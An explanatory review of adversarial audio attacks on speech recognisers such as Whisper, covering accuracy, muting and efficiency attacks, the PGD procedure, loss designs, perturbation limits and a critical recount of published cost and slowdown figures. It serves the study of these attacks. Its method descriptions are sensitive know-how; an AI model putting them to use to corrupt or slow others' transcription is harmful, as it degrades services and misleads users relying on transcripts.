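# Adversarial audio that makes speech recognition both wrong and slow

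## How speech recognition works and how it can be attacked

Automatic speech recognition software converts speech into text. Captions, dictation and voice assistants depend on it. Nearly all current recognisers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights to fit examples of audio and text.

An attacker can change what a speech recogniser writes by adding to a recording a small, carefully computed signal, called a *perturbation*, while a person still hears the original sentence. Most research has concerned *accuracy attacks*, which aim to make the transcript wrong. An *efficiency attack* makes the recogniser spend more time or computation on the recording, usually by making it write far more text than anyone spoke. A *joint attack* does both with one perturbation. How much extra work an efficiency attack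 can cause depends on what makes the recogniser stop writing, which varies between designs.

### From waveform to transcript

Researchers in this area usually test on Whisper, a family of open models from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). The models range from 39 million weights (Whisper-tiny) to 1.55 billion (Whisper-large).

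Suppose someone takes two seconds to say "please turn off the kitchen light". At 16,000 numbers per second, the recording is a list of 32,000 numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, so software cuts longer recordings into pieces and pads shorter ones with silence. It adds 28 seconds of silence to this command. The software then turns the wave into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands. Each column covers 25 milliseconds and a new column starts every 10 milliseconds, which makes 3,000 columns for the window.

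The *encoder* takes this table as input. Its first layers halve the 3,000 columns to 1,500 positions, each covering 20 milliseconds. A stack of Transformer layers, in which each position can use information from every other, then produces a list of numbers for each position. These numbers describe the sound at that position in the context of the whole window. The encoder runs once per window and does the same amount of work whatever audio the window contains.

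The *decoder* writes the text. It is autoregressive, meaning that it writes one *token* at a time (a word or part of one) and that each token depends on those before it. It starts from a few special tokens that mark the beginning of the transcript, the language, the task and whether to include timestamps. Then it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the encoder's output and the text so far. In the simplest procedure the most probable token joins the transcript and the computation repeats. For audio x and tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole transcript is a product:

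Pr(y | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) · Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) · Pr(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

After "light", the most probable token should be the *end token* (EOS in the papers), which completes the transcript. If the decoder doesn't write it, decoding stops only at the *length cap*, the largest number of tokens the software allows for one stretch of audio. Each token written before then requires another pass through the decoder.

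Radford and colleagues describe Whisper's decoder as a language model conditioned on audio. Such a model can continue a text that the audio no longer supports. They saw a mild case of this during development, when Whisper tended to add plausible but almost always incorrect speaker names because many of its training transcripts included speaker names.

### What makes a recogniser stop

Some recognisers have no end token. *SlothSpeech* (Haque, Shah and colleagues, 2023) sorts popular open models by type of decoder. A "static" decoder produces the same number of outputs for a given length of audio, then discards the extra ones. A "dynamic" decoder, such as Whisper's, continues until it writes the end token.

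The main static design is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Audio Adversarial Examples* using DeepSpeech, an older open recogniser. DeepSpeech splits the audio into 50 frames per second and, for each frame, assigns a probability to every letter, the space and a special blank symbol. Taking the most probable symbol in each frame might give "hhe–ll–lo", where a dash marks a blank. Merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks leaves "hello". Two seconds of audio make 100 frames, so the transcript cannot exceed 100 characters.

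An attacker can fill those frames with characters. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech output its maximum of 50 characters per second, though this required a louder perturbation than their ordinary attacks. The network still took no extra steps, because it computes all 100 frames whatever they contain.

An attacker can make an open-ended decoder run longer by lowering the probability of the end token, which depends on the audio like that of any other token in the vocabulary. If a perturbation moves this probability slightly below another token's when the transcript should end, the decoder writes one more token, and the end token must again be the most probable at the next step. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong, 2025) discusses earlier attacks that did the opposite, using a short adversarial snippet to trigger the end token too soon and suppress the transcript.

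Transducers, which are common in live transcription, lie between CTC and Whisper. *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2012) introduced them partly because CTC cannot produce an output longer than its input. At each step, a transducer takes one frame of audio and the text so far as input. It either outputs a symbol and stays on that frame, or outputs a "null" and moves to the next. The transcript ends when the frames run out. A recording of T frames with a transcript of U symbols therefore takes T + U steps. The audio fixes T, but the mathematical definition does not limit U.

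In principle, a perturbation that suppressed the null could hold a transducer on one frame while it kept writing output. This is an inference from the design, not a measured result. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, had no pretrained transducer to test and named the design as a next step. Haque and colleagues tested only decoders that run to an end token, as did Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) in *MORE*, which introduced the joint attack on large recognisers.

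### How small the perturbation is

Write x for the recording and δ for the perturbation, so that the recogniser receives x + δ. Papers limit δ in two ways. The peak bound ε caps the change to any single number in the recording:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) compares the overall strength of the speech with that of the perturbation, in decibels:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀( ‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂ )

Here ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. At an SNR of 35 dB the ratio inside the logarithm is 10 to the power 35/20, or about 56. The perturbation thus has about 1/56 of the amplitude of the speech, averaged in this root-mean-square sense, and about 1/3,160 of its energy. At 30 dB the amplitude is about 1/32, and at 20 dB it is 1/10. (Olivier and Raj print the formula with the 20 inside the logarithm, evidently a slip, because the bound they calculate from it fits the version above.)

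Both limits are useful because SNR averages over the whole clip, so a short loud click in a long recording could pass the SNR limit but not the peak bound. Gao and colleagues set ε to 0.002 and 0.0035, which in their recordings corresponded to average SNRs of 35 and 30 dB. Carlini and Wagner also report decibels, but their figure of −31 dB compares the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the recording, so it is not equivalent to an SNR of 31 dB.

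The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is only a rough guide to whether people can hear such a signal. Olivier and Raj estimate that noise stops disturbing comprehension at roughly 20 dB and goes unnoticed at roughly 30 to 40 dB. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that SNR measures the change to the signal, not what a listener perceives. An average SNR also hides how exposed the added sound is during pauses, when there is no speech to mask it. Gao and colleagues ran no study with human subjects, so their case for inaudibility rests only on SNR.

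### How an attacker finds it

Random noise at these levels does little harm to a good recogniser. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) reports that Whisper is impressively resistant to such noise, but shows that computed perturbations fool Whisper models of every size on a large majority of recordings. Computed perturbations are more effective because the attacker works out whether to raise or lower each number in the recording (32,000 of them in a two-second clip).

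The standard method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sets out the update rule that speech researchers have adopted. It goes like this:

1. Run the recogniser on x + δ, with δ at zero to begin with.
2. Compute a *loss*, one number that gets smaller as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants.
3. Work backwards through the network to find, for each number in the recording, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. This set of slopes is the gradient.
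4. Move every number in δ by a small fixed step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Cut back any number in δ that now exceeds the peak bound, and repeat.

Each round replaces δ with clip(δ − α · sign(∇L)), where L is the loss and clip keeps every value between −ε and ε. Olivier and Raj used 100 rounds.

Only step 2 depends on the purpose of the attack. The loss falls as the correct words become less probable in an accuracy attack, and as the end token becomes less probable in an efficiency attack. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) observe in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, a survey of attacks on energy use and delay, that many accuracy attacks can be converted into efficiency attacks by changing the objective. Because only the loss differs, the same 32,000 numbers can also be optimized for both purposes at once, although the two losses may favor conflicting changes.

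Step 3 requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them works *white-box*. A *black-box* attacker can only send in audio and read the text that comes back, so they must search by trial and error or compute the perturbation on an open model and hope that it transfers to the closed one. Carlini and Wagner, Haque and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues all worked white-box on open models. Carlini and Wagner report that they fed the altered audio directly to the recogniser, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone in between. These studies' findings about small perturbations therefore apply primarily to attackers with that degree of access.

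### Counting the errors

*Word error rate* (WER) is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken, which is six for "Please turn off the kitchen light".

| Transcript | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| please turn on the kitchen light | 1 substitution | 1/6 = 17% |
| please turn off the light | 1 deletion | 1/6 = 17% |
| police tern of a chicken flight | 6 substitutions | 6/6 = 100% |
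| please turn off the kitchen light the light the light the light the light | 8 insertions | 8/6 = 133% |

The last transcript contains every spoken word in the right order but still scores worse than the one in which every word is wrong. WER has no upper limit because a transcript can contain any number of inserted words. In one of Olivier and Raj's tests, a perturbation computed on one model and replayed on another gave a WER of 121%.

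This complicates any study of transcripts that run too long, because a high WER may come from misheard words or just from extra ones. Gao and colleagues cut each transcript to the length of the correct text before scoring it, and cap the result at 100%. Under that rule, the last line of the table has a WER of zero. Their WER figures therefore cover only the start of the output, and the extra words affect only their separate token count.

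### Where the two kinds of attack came from

Attacks on the accuracy of speech recognition began several years before Whisper. In the best-known early result, from 2018, Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from a public collection, picked ten wrong sentences at random for each, and made DeepSpeech transcribe every recording as each of its ten sentences. The perturbations averaged −31 dB on their scale, and each example took about an hour to produce on one graphics card. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe music as speech, or transcribe speech as nothing. They had little interest in transcripts that were merely wrong, remarking that a misspelt word does little for an adversary. Much of the later work on Whisper, including the accuracy half of the joint attack, aims to cause such undirected errors, but on a much larger scale.

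*Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (Khare, Aralikatte and Mani, 2018) describes an attack that does not use gradients. It starts with 100 copies of a recording, each with random noise added, then mixes and mutates the most successful copies for up to 50 generations. Its objectives are to change the transcript a lot while changing the sound very little, and it does not try to increase computation. Gao and colleagues also call their joint attack multi-objective, but their objectives are transcription error and output length.

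Khare and colleagues did test their recordings on listeners. The 27 participants told altered clips from originals no better than chance, though 27% of responses mentioned audible ticks. The paper's headline result, a rise in WER of up to 980%, needs more caution. The figure comes from a rise from 0.5 to 5.4 on short clips. Elsewhere the paper treats such values as numbers of words, so they seem to be errors per clip rather than rates like those in the table above.

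Efficiency attacks were first developed outside speech recognition. In 2020 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described "sponge examples", inputs that make a neural network use more energy and time. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues trace the field to that paper. They say earlier research on neural networks had neglected availability, which security engineers consider alongside confidentiality and integrity. Shumailov's group used two effects. Some hardware saves energy by skipping zeros inside the network, and an input can be built to leave few zeros to skip. The other effect, as summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), is that inputs of equal size can take very different amounts of time and energy to process. The first effect does not need an end token, so it could still be used to raise a CTC recogniser's energy use, although such a recogniser cannot be made to take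 more steps.

The sponge attack results are also historical, but the effects were large. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that, with white-box access, the attacks increased language models' energy use and delay roughly thirtyfold. In a black-box test on a commercial translation service, one input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

Attacks on programs that generate text until they produce an end token followed in 2022, first on machine translation and image captioning. Haque and colleagues applied the idea to speech recognition in 2023, and Gao and colleagues combined it with the accuracy attack in January 2026. By August 2026, *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) had applied PGD to three open models that respond conversationally to speech, and it counted an attack as successful only when the model's output reached the length limit.

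## What calculation says about the cost of a longer transcript

An efficiency attack adds tokens to a transcript but leaves the encoder's work unchanged. The damage therefore depends on the encoder's share of the total work, which is very different when measured in arithmetic operations than in seconds.

### A fixed cost plus a cost per token

An appendix to *MORE* sets out the costs of a Transformer recogniser. In slightly simplified notation, and leaving out constant factors, Gao and colleagues give these for a transcript of ℓ tokens:

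Encoder: N · (F²·d + F·d·m)

Decoder: N · (ℓ²·d + ℓ·F·d + ℓ·d·m) + ℓ·V

N is the number of layers, F is the number of audio positions, and V is the vocabulary size. The width d is how many numbers describe each position, and m is the width of the feed-forward block inside each layer. In Whisper, the encoder and decoder have the same depth and width, and F is 1,500. *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024) also gives this value of F.

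The encoder line doesn't contain ℓ. In the decoder line, ℓ·F·d is the computation for *cross-attention*, in which each new token attends to all 1,500 audio positions. This amount is the same for every token, as are the terms with m and V. Only *self-attention*, in which each token attends to the tokens before it, takes more computation per token as the transcript grows. The tenth token has nine predecessors and the 300th has 299, so total self-attention computation grows as ℓ².

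Radford and colleagues list N as 32 and d as 1,280 for Whisper-large. In the reference code from OpenAI (2022), the feed-forward block is four times as wide as d, and the multilingual models have 51,865 vocabulary entries. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOPs, every time the model uses it. The results below are calculated from these dimensions, and none of the papers reports them.

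| Work in Whisper-large | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Encoder weights, at 1,500 positions | 1.89 trillion |
| Encoder self-attention | 0.37 trillion |
| First layers, which halve the spectrogram | 0.02 trillion |
| Preparing the audio for cross-attention | 0.31 trillion |
| **Fixed total** | **2.59 trillion** |
| Decoder weights, per token | 1.60 billion |
| Cross-attention, per token | 0.25 billion |
| Self-attention, at the 300th token | 0.05 billion |

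The number of operations therefore grows almost linearly with transcript length. It is about 2.59 trillion plus 1.85 billion for each token. Over a 301-token transcript, self-attention makes up about 1.3% of the decoder's work on tokens. It would match the rest of the decoder's work for a token only after about 11,300 tokens, which is about 25 times the most Whisper can write.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless emphasise the quadratic term, which an error in their slowdown formula exaggerates. Dividing the decoder's computation by its width, d, should leave m in the last term, but they print m/d, which for Whisper-large is 4 instead of 5,120. But when they timed Whisper-large at different output lengths, time rose almost linearly.

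### The length cap

The transcript cannot grow indefinitely because Whisper's decoder holds at most 448 tokens. A third-party documentation page, *whisper model*, lists this limit and the 1,500 audio positions among the model's dimensions. OpenAI's code stops decoding when the whole sequence exceeds the limit, counting the special tokens at the start and any text carried over from the previous window.

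The default limit in that code is lower. The decoder may write at most 224 tokens, half its context, in one attempt, which leaves the other half for earlier text. *DecodingOptions*, which documents a later version of the code, gives the same default.

Gao and colleagues took their models from Hugging Face, which distributes open models along with its own software for running them. In a forum post there, *The output sequence length of Whisper ASR model*, a user complains that they can't raise the maximum above 448 tokens. A forum post is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the attacked transcripts that Gao and colleagues print, which are 303 to 387 tokens long. Whisper-large's average of 301 tokens under their joint attack would be impossible with a limit of 224. A limit of 224 would also mean that an attack could lengthen a typical 22-token transcript about tenfold at most, rather than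 the nearly fourteenfold they report.

The cap also limits the attack's growth. Gao and colleagues calculate that an attack that doubles the transcript each round could quadruple the self-attention work each round until the transcript reaches the maximum length. A 22-token transcript can double only four times, to 352 tokens, because a fifth doubling would exceed the cap of 448. The damage is greater when the cap is higher. Haque and colleagues allowed 1,001 tokens on another open model, Speech2Text, and all their altered recordings reached that limit.

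However, OpenAI's code applies the cap to each attempt, and it may attempt the same 30 seconds several times. After each attempt, it checks how well the text compresses and how much probability the model assigned to the tokens it chose. Text that compresses by a factor of more than 2.4 counts as a failure, because heavy repetition usually means the decoder is stuck in a loop. The code then runs the encoder and decoder again with a higher *temperature*, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random. It tries up to six temperatures.

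A transcript that repeats one phrase a hundred times would fail this check. If all six attempts ran to the default limit, Whisper-large would write 1,344 tokens for a single window and perform about 18 trillion operations, roughly seven times as many as for an ordinary 22-token transcript. This is an upper bound, because the added randomness is meant to break loops. If the second attempt succeeds, the window takes only a little over twice the usual computation. Gao and colleagues' formula for the victim's computation assumes a single attempt.

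### Recounting the operations

Gao and colleagues estimate that their attack raises the number of operations per recording by a factor of about 9 to 14. Their formula adds the encoder's operations to the number of tokens times twice the number of weights in the model, but their figures leave the encoder out. For Whisper-large without an attack, 22 tokens × 2 × 1.55 billion weights gives 68.2 billion FLOPs, which matches their figure. With the attack, 301 × 2 × 1.55 billion gives their 933.1 billion. The other four model sizes follow the same pattern, so the reported increase is just the ratio of the token counts with and without the attack.

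They justify this by pointing out that the encoder runs once per recording and the decoder once per token. That is true, but the encoder's single run covers 1,500 positions. In Whisper-large, the fixed work takes as much computation as generating 1,400 tokens, and no transcript can be a third that long. Their formula also counts the encoder's weights in the computation for every token, although the decoder doesn't use them. This overestimates the computation per token by a factor of about 1.7, but it has a much smaller effect than leaving out the encoder's run.

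The table below uses the same token counts as Gao and colleagues and adds the processing that doesn't depend on transcript length. The average is 22 tokens without the attack and between 214 and 301 with it. These counts come from white-box attacks on 500 recordings of read English at 35 dB.

| Whisper size | Tokens under attack | Increase in Gao and colleagues | FLOPs without attack | FLOPs with attack | Recounted increase |
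|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 296 | 13.5× | 42 billion | 60 billion | 1.4× |
| Base | 300 | 13.6× | 99 billion | 132 billion | 1.3× |
| Small | 214 | 9.7× | 394 billion | 459 billion | 1.2× |
| Medium | 234 | 10.6× | 1.31 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 1.2× |
| Large | 301 | 13.7× | 2.63 trillion | 3.15 trillion | 1.2× |

The exact increase depends on which operations are counted. A simpler count for Whisper-large, with 1.9 trillion operations for the encoder's weights and 1.8 billion per token, gives a factor of 1.26 instead of 1.20. Whisper-tiny has the largest increase because its layers are small but its vocabulary is as large as the bigger models', so scoring the vocabulary takes more than half of the computation for each token. Even if an attack filled all 448 token positions, the number of operations would rise by a factor of about 1.3 for Whisper-large and 1.7 for Whisper-tiny.

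This recount assumes that the software prepares the audio for cross-attention once and then reuses the result. OpenAI's early code repeats the preparation for every token. A comment in the code describes the reuse, but the line below it looks up the stored result with a fresh calculation as the fallback, and Python performs that calculation before checking whether a stored result exists. This adds 0.31 trillion operations per token for Whisper-large. In that version, a transcript at the default limit of 224 tokens would take about eight times as many operations as one of 22 tokens. A large rise in FLOPs is therefore possible, but it would come from inefficient code that Whisper's design doesn't require.

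### Why time behaves differently

A 20% rise in operations could still cause a delay that the victim notices, because operations don't all take the same time. A graphics processor can work on all 1,500 audio positions together, since the whole recording is available from the start, but the decoder can't compute the tenth token until it has the ninth. For each token, the processor has to fetch the decoder's weights from memory and run through every layer. It uses most of those weights only once per token, so much of its capacity for arithmetic sits idle.

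Haque and colleagues' timings make it possible to estimate the size of this effect. On LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, Whisper wrote an average of 22.95 tokens in 376 milliseconds for the original recordings. For recordings altered by their efficiency attack, it wrote 42.82 tokens in 637 milliseconds. The extra 19.87 tokens took 261 milliseconds, or about 13 milliseconds each. Subtracting the time for 22.95 tokens from 376 milliseconds leaves about 75 milliseconds of fixed time:

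time ≈ 75 ms + 13 ms × tokens

The same calculation on their other two speech collections gives 13 and 15 milliseconds per token. The line predicts 0.36 seconds for 22 tokens and about 4 seconds for 300. So a transcript of the length Gao and colleagues induced would take about 11 times as long as a normal one.

This extrapolates far beyond the averages it is based on, which are all below 43 tokens. However, Haque and colleagues also list the longest transcript and the longest delay in each test, and the line fits most of these pairs well. They don't state whether both maxima come from the same recording, but that is probably often the case.

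| Longest transcript (tokens) | Longest measured delay | Delay predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1.43 s | 1.41 s |
| 151 | 2.07 s | 2.06 s |
| 173 | 2.29 s | 2.35 s |
| 249 | 3.59 s | 3.35 s |
| 366 | 5.64 s | 4.88 s |
| 441 | 6.01 s | 5.87 s |

The bigger uncertainty is that Haque and colleagues don't give the size of their Whisper model. A larger model or a slower processor would change both constants, so the 4 seconds are an estimate for their set-up. The straight-line relation has better support, because Gao and colleagues found nearly the same shape for Whisper-large on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

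The fixed part of Whisper's work takes as many operations as generating about 600 to 1,400 tokens, depending on the model's size. On Haque and colleagues' system, it took only as long as generating about six tokens, so each operation in the decoder took at least a hundred times as long as one in the encoder. Gao and colleagues' factors of 9 to 14 are therefore badly wrong as counts of FLOPs but fairly close as estimates of delay. The number of tokens is a better guide than the number of operations to how long a person waits for a transcript.

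A 4-second delay for one user needn't take up 4 seconds of a shared server's full capacity, because the server can process several recordings together and apply each weight it fetches to all of them. The capacity the attack uses lies somewhere between the two measures and depends on how the server groups its work.

### What the attack costs the attacker

Crafting the perturbation takes computation too. Gao and colleagues estimate that one step of gradient descent takes two to three times as much computation as a forward pass through the recogniser. Each step changes the audio, so the attacker also has to run the encoder again every time, whereas the victim runs it once, with or without the attack.

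Haque and colleagues used 100 steps per recording. Gao and colleagues used 50 steps to make the transcript wrong before they began to lengthen it, but didn't give the total, so 100 is a reasonable figure for a comparison. On Whisper-large, 100 steps would take between 0.5 and 0.95 quadrillion operations. Transcribing the finished file takes the victim about 0.52 trillion more operations than transcribing the original recording. The victim would have to transcribe the file between 1,000 and 1,800 times before its extra operations equaled the attacker's.

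The attacker does much better when we count seconds. During an attack step, the decoder receives the whole target text in advance (*teacher forcing*), so it can compute all positions together instead of one by one. If a forward pass takes about as long as the fixed part plus one token, or some 88 milliseconds on Haque and colleagues' system, then 100 steps, each two to three times that long, take 18 to 26 seconds. The victim loses about 3.7 seconds per transcription, so five to seven transcriptions would match the attacker's time. The true number is somewhat higher, because Gao and colleagues' attack also generates a full transcript each time it sets a longer target.

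A weaker attack file must be transcribed many more times before the total delay exceeds the time spent making it. Haque and colleagues' procedure checks the length of the transcript after each of its 100 steps. At 0.38 to 0.64 seconds per transcript, these checks alone take 38 to 64 seconds. On LibriSpeech, the resulting file delayed Whisper by only 0.26 seconds on average, so it would take at least 145 transcriptions for the total delay to match the time spent on the checks.

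All these estimates assume white-box access. A black-box search can take far more computation. The evolutionary attack by Khare and colleagues uses 100 candidates and up to 50 generations, so it could require about 5,000 runs of the recogniser for one recording.

A crafted file used only once is therefore a poor way to waste someone's computing power, because the attacker uses more than the victim does. This changes if the file is transcribed many times, whether by one system repeatedly or by many systems, as might happen with a popular video or a recorded announcement. It also changes if someone else pays for the attacker's computation, for instance through a stolen account. An attacker who only wants to delay one reply by 4 seconds may not care about using more computing power than the victim.

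## Laboratory experiments that attack accuracy or speed alone

Most experiments have tested one kind of attack at a time, and most measured only the property under attack. Papers on accuracy attacks rarely report delay, and the first paper on an efficiency attack against speech recognition reported no error rates. The experiments still show that an attack can cause either kind of damage alone or both together. A recogniser can write nothing and finish early, or it can write too much and make mistakes. A model that answers speech can also give a correct answer and then fail to stop. In all the main experiments below, the attacker had white-box access to open models.

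### Wrong words

*There is more than one kind of robustness*, by Olivier and Raj, was an early test of accuracy attacks on Whisper. Perturbations with SNRs of 35 to 45 dB succeeded both in untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong transcript, and in targeted attacks, which aim for a sentence chosen by the attacker. Whisper's multilingual models were also vulnerable through language detection, because the decoder predicts a token for the recording's language before it produces any text. A perturbation that changes this prediction can corrupt the rest of the transcript. Recognition of languages with little training data was especially easy to degrade.

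These results date from 2022, and later tests suggest that larger models are somewhat better protected. When Gao and colleagues ran an untargeted PGD attack at 35 dB, WER rose from 7% to 93% on Whisper-tiny but only from 3% to 33% on Whisper-large. An accuracy attack of this kind adds almost no processing time because it does little to lengthen the output. Transcripts grew from 22 to 35 tokens on Whisper-tiny and stayed at 22 on Whisper-large.

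Some newer accuracy attacks generate new speech instead of adding a faint signal to the recording. The one in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters the features that a separate speech model extracts from the recording, then uses a vocoder, a network that turns such features into sound, to produce the new speech. Because the vocoder regenerates the whole wave, SNR is a poor guide to how the result sounds, so the paper uses measures of perceived speech quality instead.

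Loudness matters a great deal when comparing accuracy attacks. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of models that combine sound, images and text, includes two attacks that raised Whisper's WER by 96 and 97 percentage points. Their distortion had about 1.5 and 14 times the energy of the speech, whereas a perturbation at 35 dB has about 1/3,160 of it, so these results don't show that the attacks are stronger than those in the 35 dB tests.

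### Silencing the recogniser

An attacker can also make a transcript wrong by ending it too soon. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper write the end token first. The attacker places this sound before the speech and leaves the speech unchanged.

One segment works for nearly any recording, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance what the speaker will say. To find it, Raina and colleagues kept Whisper's weights fixed and adjusted only the segment's 10,240 numbers. They put the segment before each of the 2,864 recordings in a LibriSpeech development set and used gradients to raise the probability, across all the recordings, that the transcript's first token would be the end token. After each update they cut back any number larger than 0.02. The search took between half an hour and eight and a half hours on one data-centre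 graphics processor, depending on the size of the model.

They then tested the segments on 2,939 new recordings and eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, with a separate segment for each model. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts came out empty. The average transcript length fell from nearly 18 words to less than one, while a random segment of the same length had no effect. Whisper's software has a check for recordings without speech, but it flagged none of these recordings, so the transcripts were empty even though the model had detected speech.

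The recordings that the attack failed to mute completely were mostly long. Whisper-tiny would normally have transcribed about 75 words from each, but the attack cut this to 11. Nearly all the errors in these transcripts were deletions, so a muting attack that only partly succeeds shortens the transcript and leaves the remaining words mostly unchanged.

A segment trained on audiobooks also muted more than 90% of recordings from TED talks, television and volunteers reading aloud. The attack was less reliable when Whisper translated. For French speech, the segment for Whisper-tiny muted 99.9% of the English translations, but the one for Whisper-medium muted only 10.5%. A segment for one model did not mute another unless the attackers trained it on both, and even then it often failed.

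The segment is easier to hear than its length suggests, because its peak bound of 0.02 is ten times the smaller bound that Gao and colleagues used, and it plays before the speech, where no voice can mask it. Raina and colleagues argue that it is short and weaker than normal speech, and they expect it to sound like static, but they report no listening test.

Wong tested whether quieter or shorter segments would also work, using TED talks and two English-only models, tiny.en and small.en. Segments of 0.64 seconds with a peak amplitude of 0.005 still silenced all the recordings on tiny.en and 98% on small.en. Halving the peak again, to 0.0025, reduced these rates to 74% and 9%. Segments of 0.4 seconds with a peak of 0.005 silenced 80% of the recordings on tiny.en and 95% on small.en.

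Wong then relaxed the objective, hoping that an easier goal would allow an even less noticeable segment. In this version, called *partial suppression*, the end token may come anywhere in the first few positions, and training raises its average probability over all of them. The table gives the share of empty transcripts on tiny.en under each objective.

| Segment | End token must come first | End token may come a little later |
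|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s, peak 0.005 | 100% | 96% |
| 0.64 s, peak 0.0025 | 74% | 43% |
| 0.64 s, peak 0.00125 | 4% | 9% |
| 0.4 s, peak 0.005 | 80% | 98% |
| 0.3 s, peak 0.005 | 38% | 88% |
| 0.2 s, peak 0.005 | 22% | 6% |

(These figures come from the paper's appendix, because its summary table seems to have exchanged the two models' results for partial suppression.)

The relaxed objective did better with segments of 0.3 and 0.4 seconds, but worse with most of the quieter ones. Wong's argument for very quiet segments depends on WER. At a peak of 0.00125, partial suppression raised tiny.en's WER from about 37% to 97%. However, the transcripts were still 90% of their normal length, and BLEU, a score for overlap with the correct text, fell only from 0.65 to 0.56. Because WER has no upper limit, a few transcripts with many inserted words could produce these results, so they don't show that the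 attack ruined most of the transcripts.

On small.en, partial suppression with a 0.64-second segment and a peak of 0.005 silenced 4% of recordings in one test and 22.5% in another, apparently because the training hadn't converged. Wong ran most of the tests only once, on 250 recordings, so they need repeating before anyone relies on the gain from shorter segments.

A muting attack raises the probability of the end token, so the decoder stops almost at once. The empty transcript has a WER of 100% because every spoken word counts as a deletion. An efficiency attack lowers the probability of the same token to keep the decoder running.

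### Making the transcript run on

In *SlothSpeech*, Haque and colleagues tried to increase running time, which has no usable gradient. They used transcript length as a proxy, but length changes only in whole tokens. They therefore targeted the probability of the end token, which determines the length and changes smoothly with the audio.

Their loss has three parts. The first is the average score of the end token over all n positions in the current transcript. The second concerns only the last position, where the end token has just won. There the attack looks at the runner-up, the token with the second-highest probability, since this is the easiest one to push into first place. The third is the size of the perturbation, which keeps the change to the recording small. Written out, with c as a weight that they set to 1:

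L = ‖δ‖ + c · [ average score of the end token + score of the runner-up at position n ]

The second plus sign contradicts the paper's text. The text says that the runner-up should become more probable, but lowering this loss makes it less probable. Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.6 at the last position and the runner-up 0.3. The attacker wants to close that gap of 0.3, which the loss would measure if it subtracted the runner-up's probability. Instead, the loss adds the two probabilities, and their total of 0.9 can fall while the end token remains more probable than the runner-up.

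The printed algorithm doesn't resolve this, because it adds the gradient to the audio where descent would subtract it. Adding the gradient makes the runner-up more probable, as intended, but also raises the end token's score and enlarges the perturbation. Neither adding nor subtracting it gives the attack that the text describes. The code behind the experiments presumably had the right signs, since the transcripts did get longer. Gao and colleagues subtract the rival's probability in their version of this loss.

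The attack keeps whichever version of the recording gave the longest transcript, and it has no fixed limit on loudness. Haque and colleagues report that their perturbations were mostly about as large as the random noise they used for comparison, but they give no SNR, so their results can't be compared with the 35 dB tests.

They attacked the open models Whisper, Speech2Text and Speech2Text2, using recordings from the public collections LibriSpeech, OpenSLR and VCTK. The table gives averages for the version of the attack that measures the perturbation by its total energy. The version that limits the perturbation's peak caused broadly similar delays.

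| Model | Recordings | Tokens, before and after | Latency, before and after | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech2Text | LibriSpeech | 22 → 1,001 | 0.22 s → 8.7 s | 40× |
| Speech2Text | OpenSLR | 91 → 1,001 | 0.93 s → 8.8 s | 9× |
| Speech2Text | VCTK | 22 → 1,001 | 0.24 s → 10.1 s | 42× |
| Speech2Text2 | LibriSpeech | 24 → 153 | 0.57 s → 10.7 s | 19× |
| Speech2Text2 | OpenSLR | 24 → 316 | 0.89 s → 16.1 s | 18× |
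| Speech2Text2 | VCTK | 18 → 261 | 0.72 s → 12.7 s | 18× |
| Whisper | LibriSpeech | 23 → 43 | 0.38 s → 0.64 s | 1.7× |
| Whisper | OpenSLR | 22 → 37 | 0.38 s → 0.60 s | 1.6× |
| Whisper | VCTK | 18 → 32 | 0.31 s → 0.50 s | 1.6× |

The paper's headline claim that latency can rise to 40 times its normal value comes from Speech2Text, where the 1,001-token cap on output length determined the size of the slowdown. On LibriSpeech, each extra token took about 9 milliseconds. With a cap of 200 tokens, still ample for a typical 22-token transcript, the same attack would have made the model about 8 times slower.

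The attack exaggerated a fault that Speech2Text and Speech2Text2 already had. Speech2Text had trouble stopping even without an attack. At least one unaltered OpenSLR recording reached the cap, which helps explain the high average of 91 tokens for that collection, and random noise pushed at least one VCTK recording to the cap as well. On Speech2Text2, random noise alone tripled the average latency on LibriSpeech. The two versions of the attack took almost exactly the same time on that model and dataset, 10.7 seconds, although one produced 153 tokens on average and the other 430, so one of the token counts is probably wrong.

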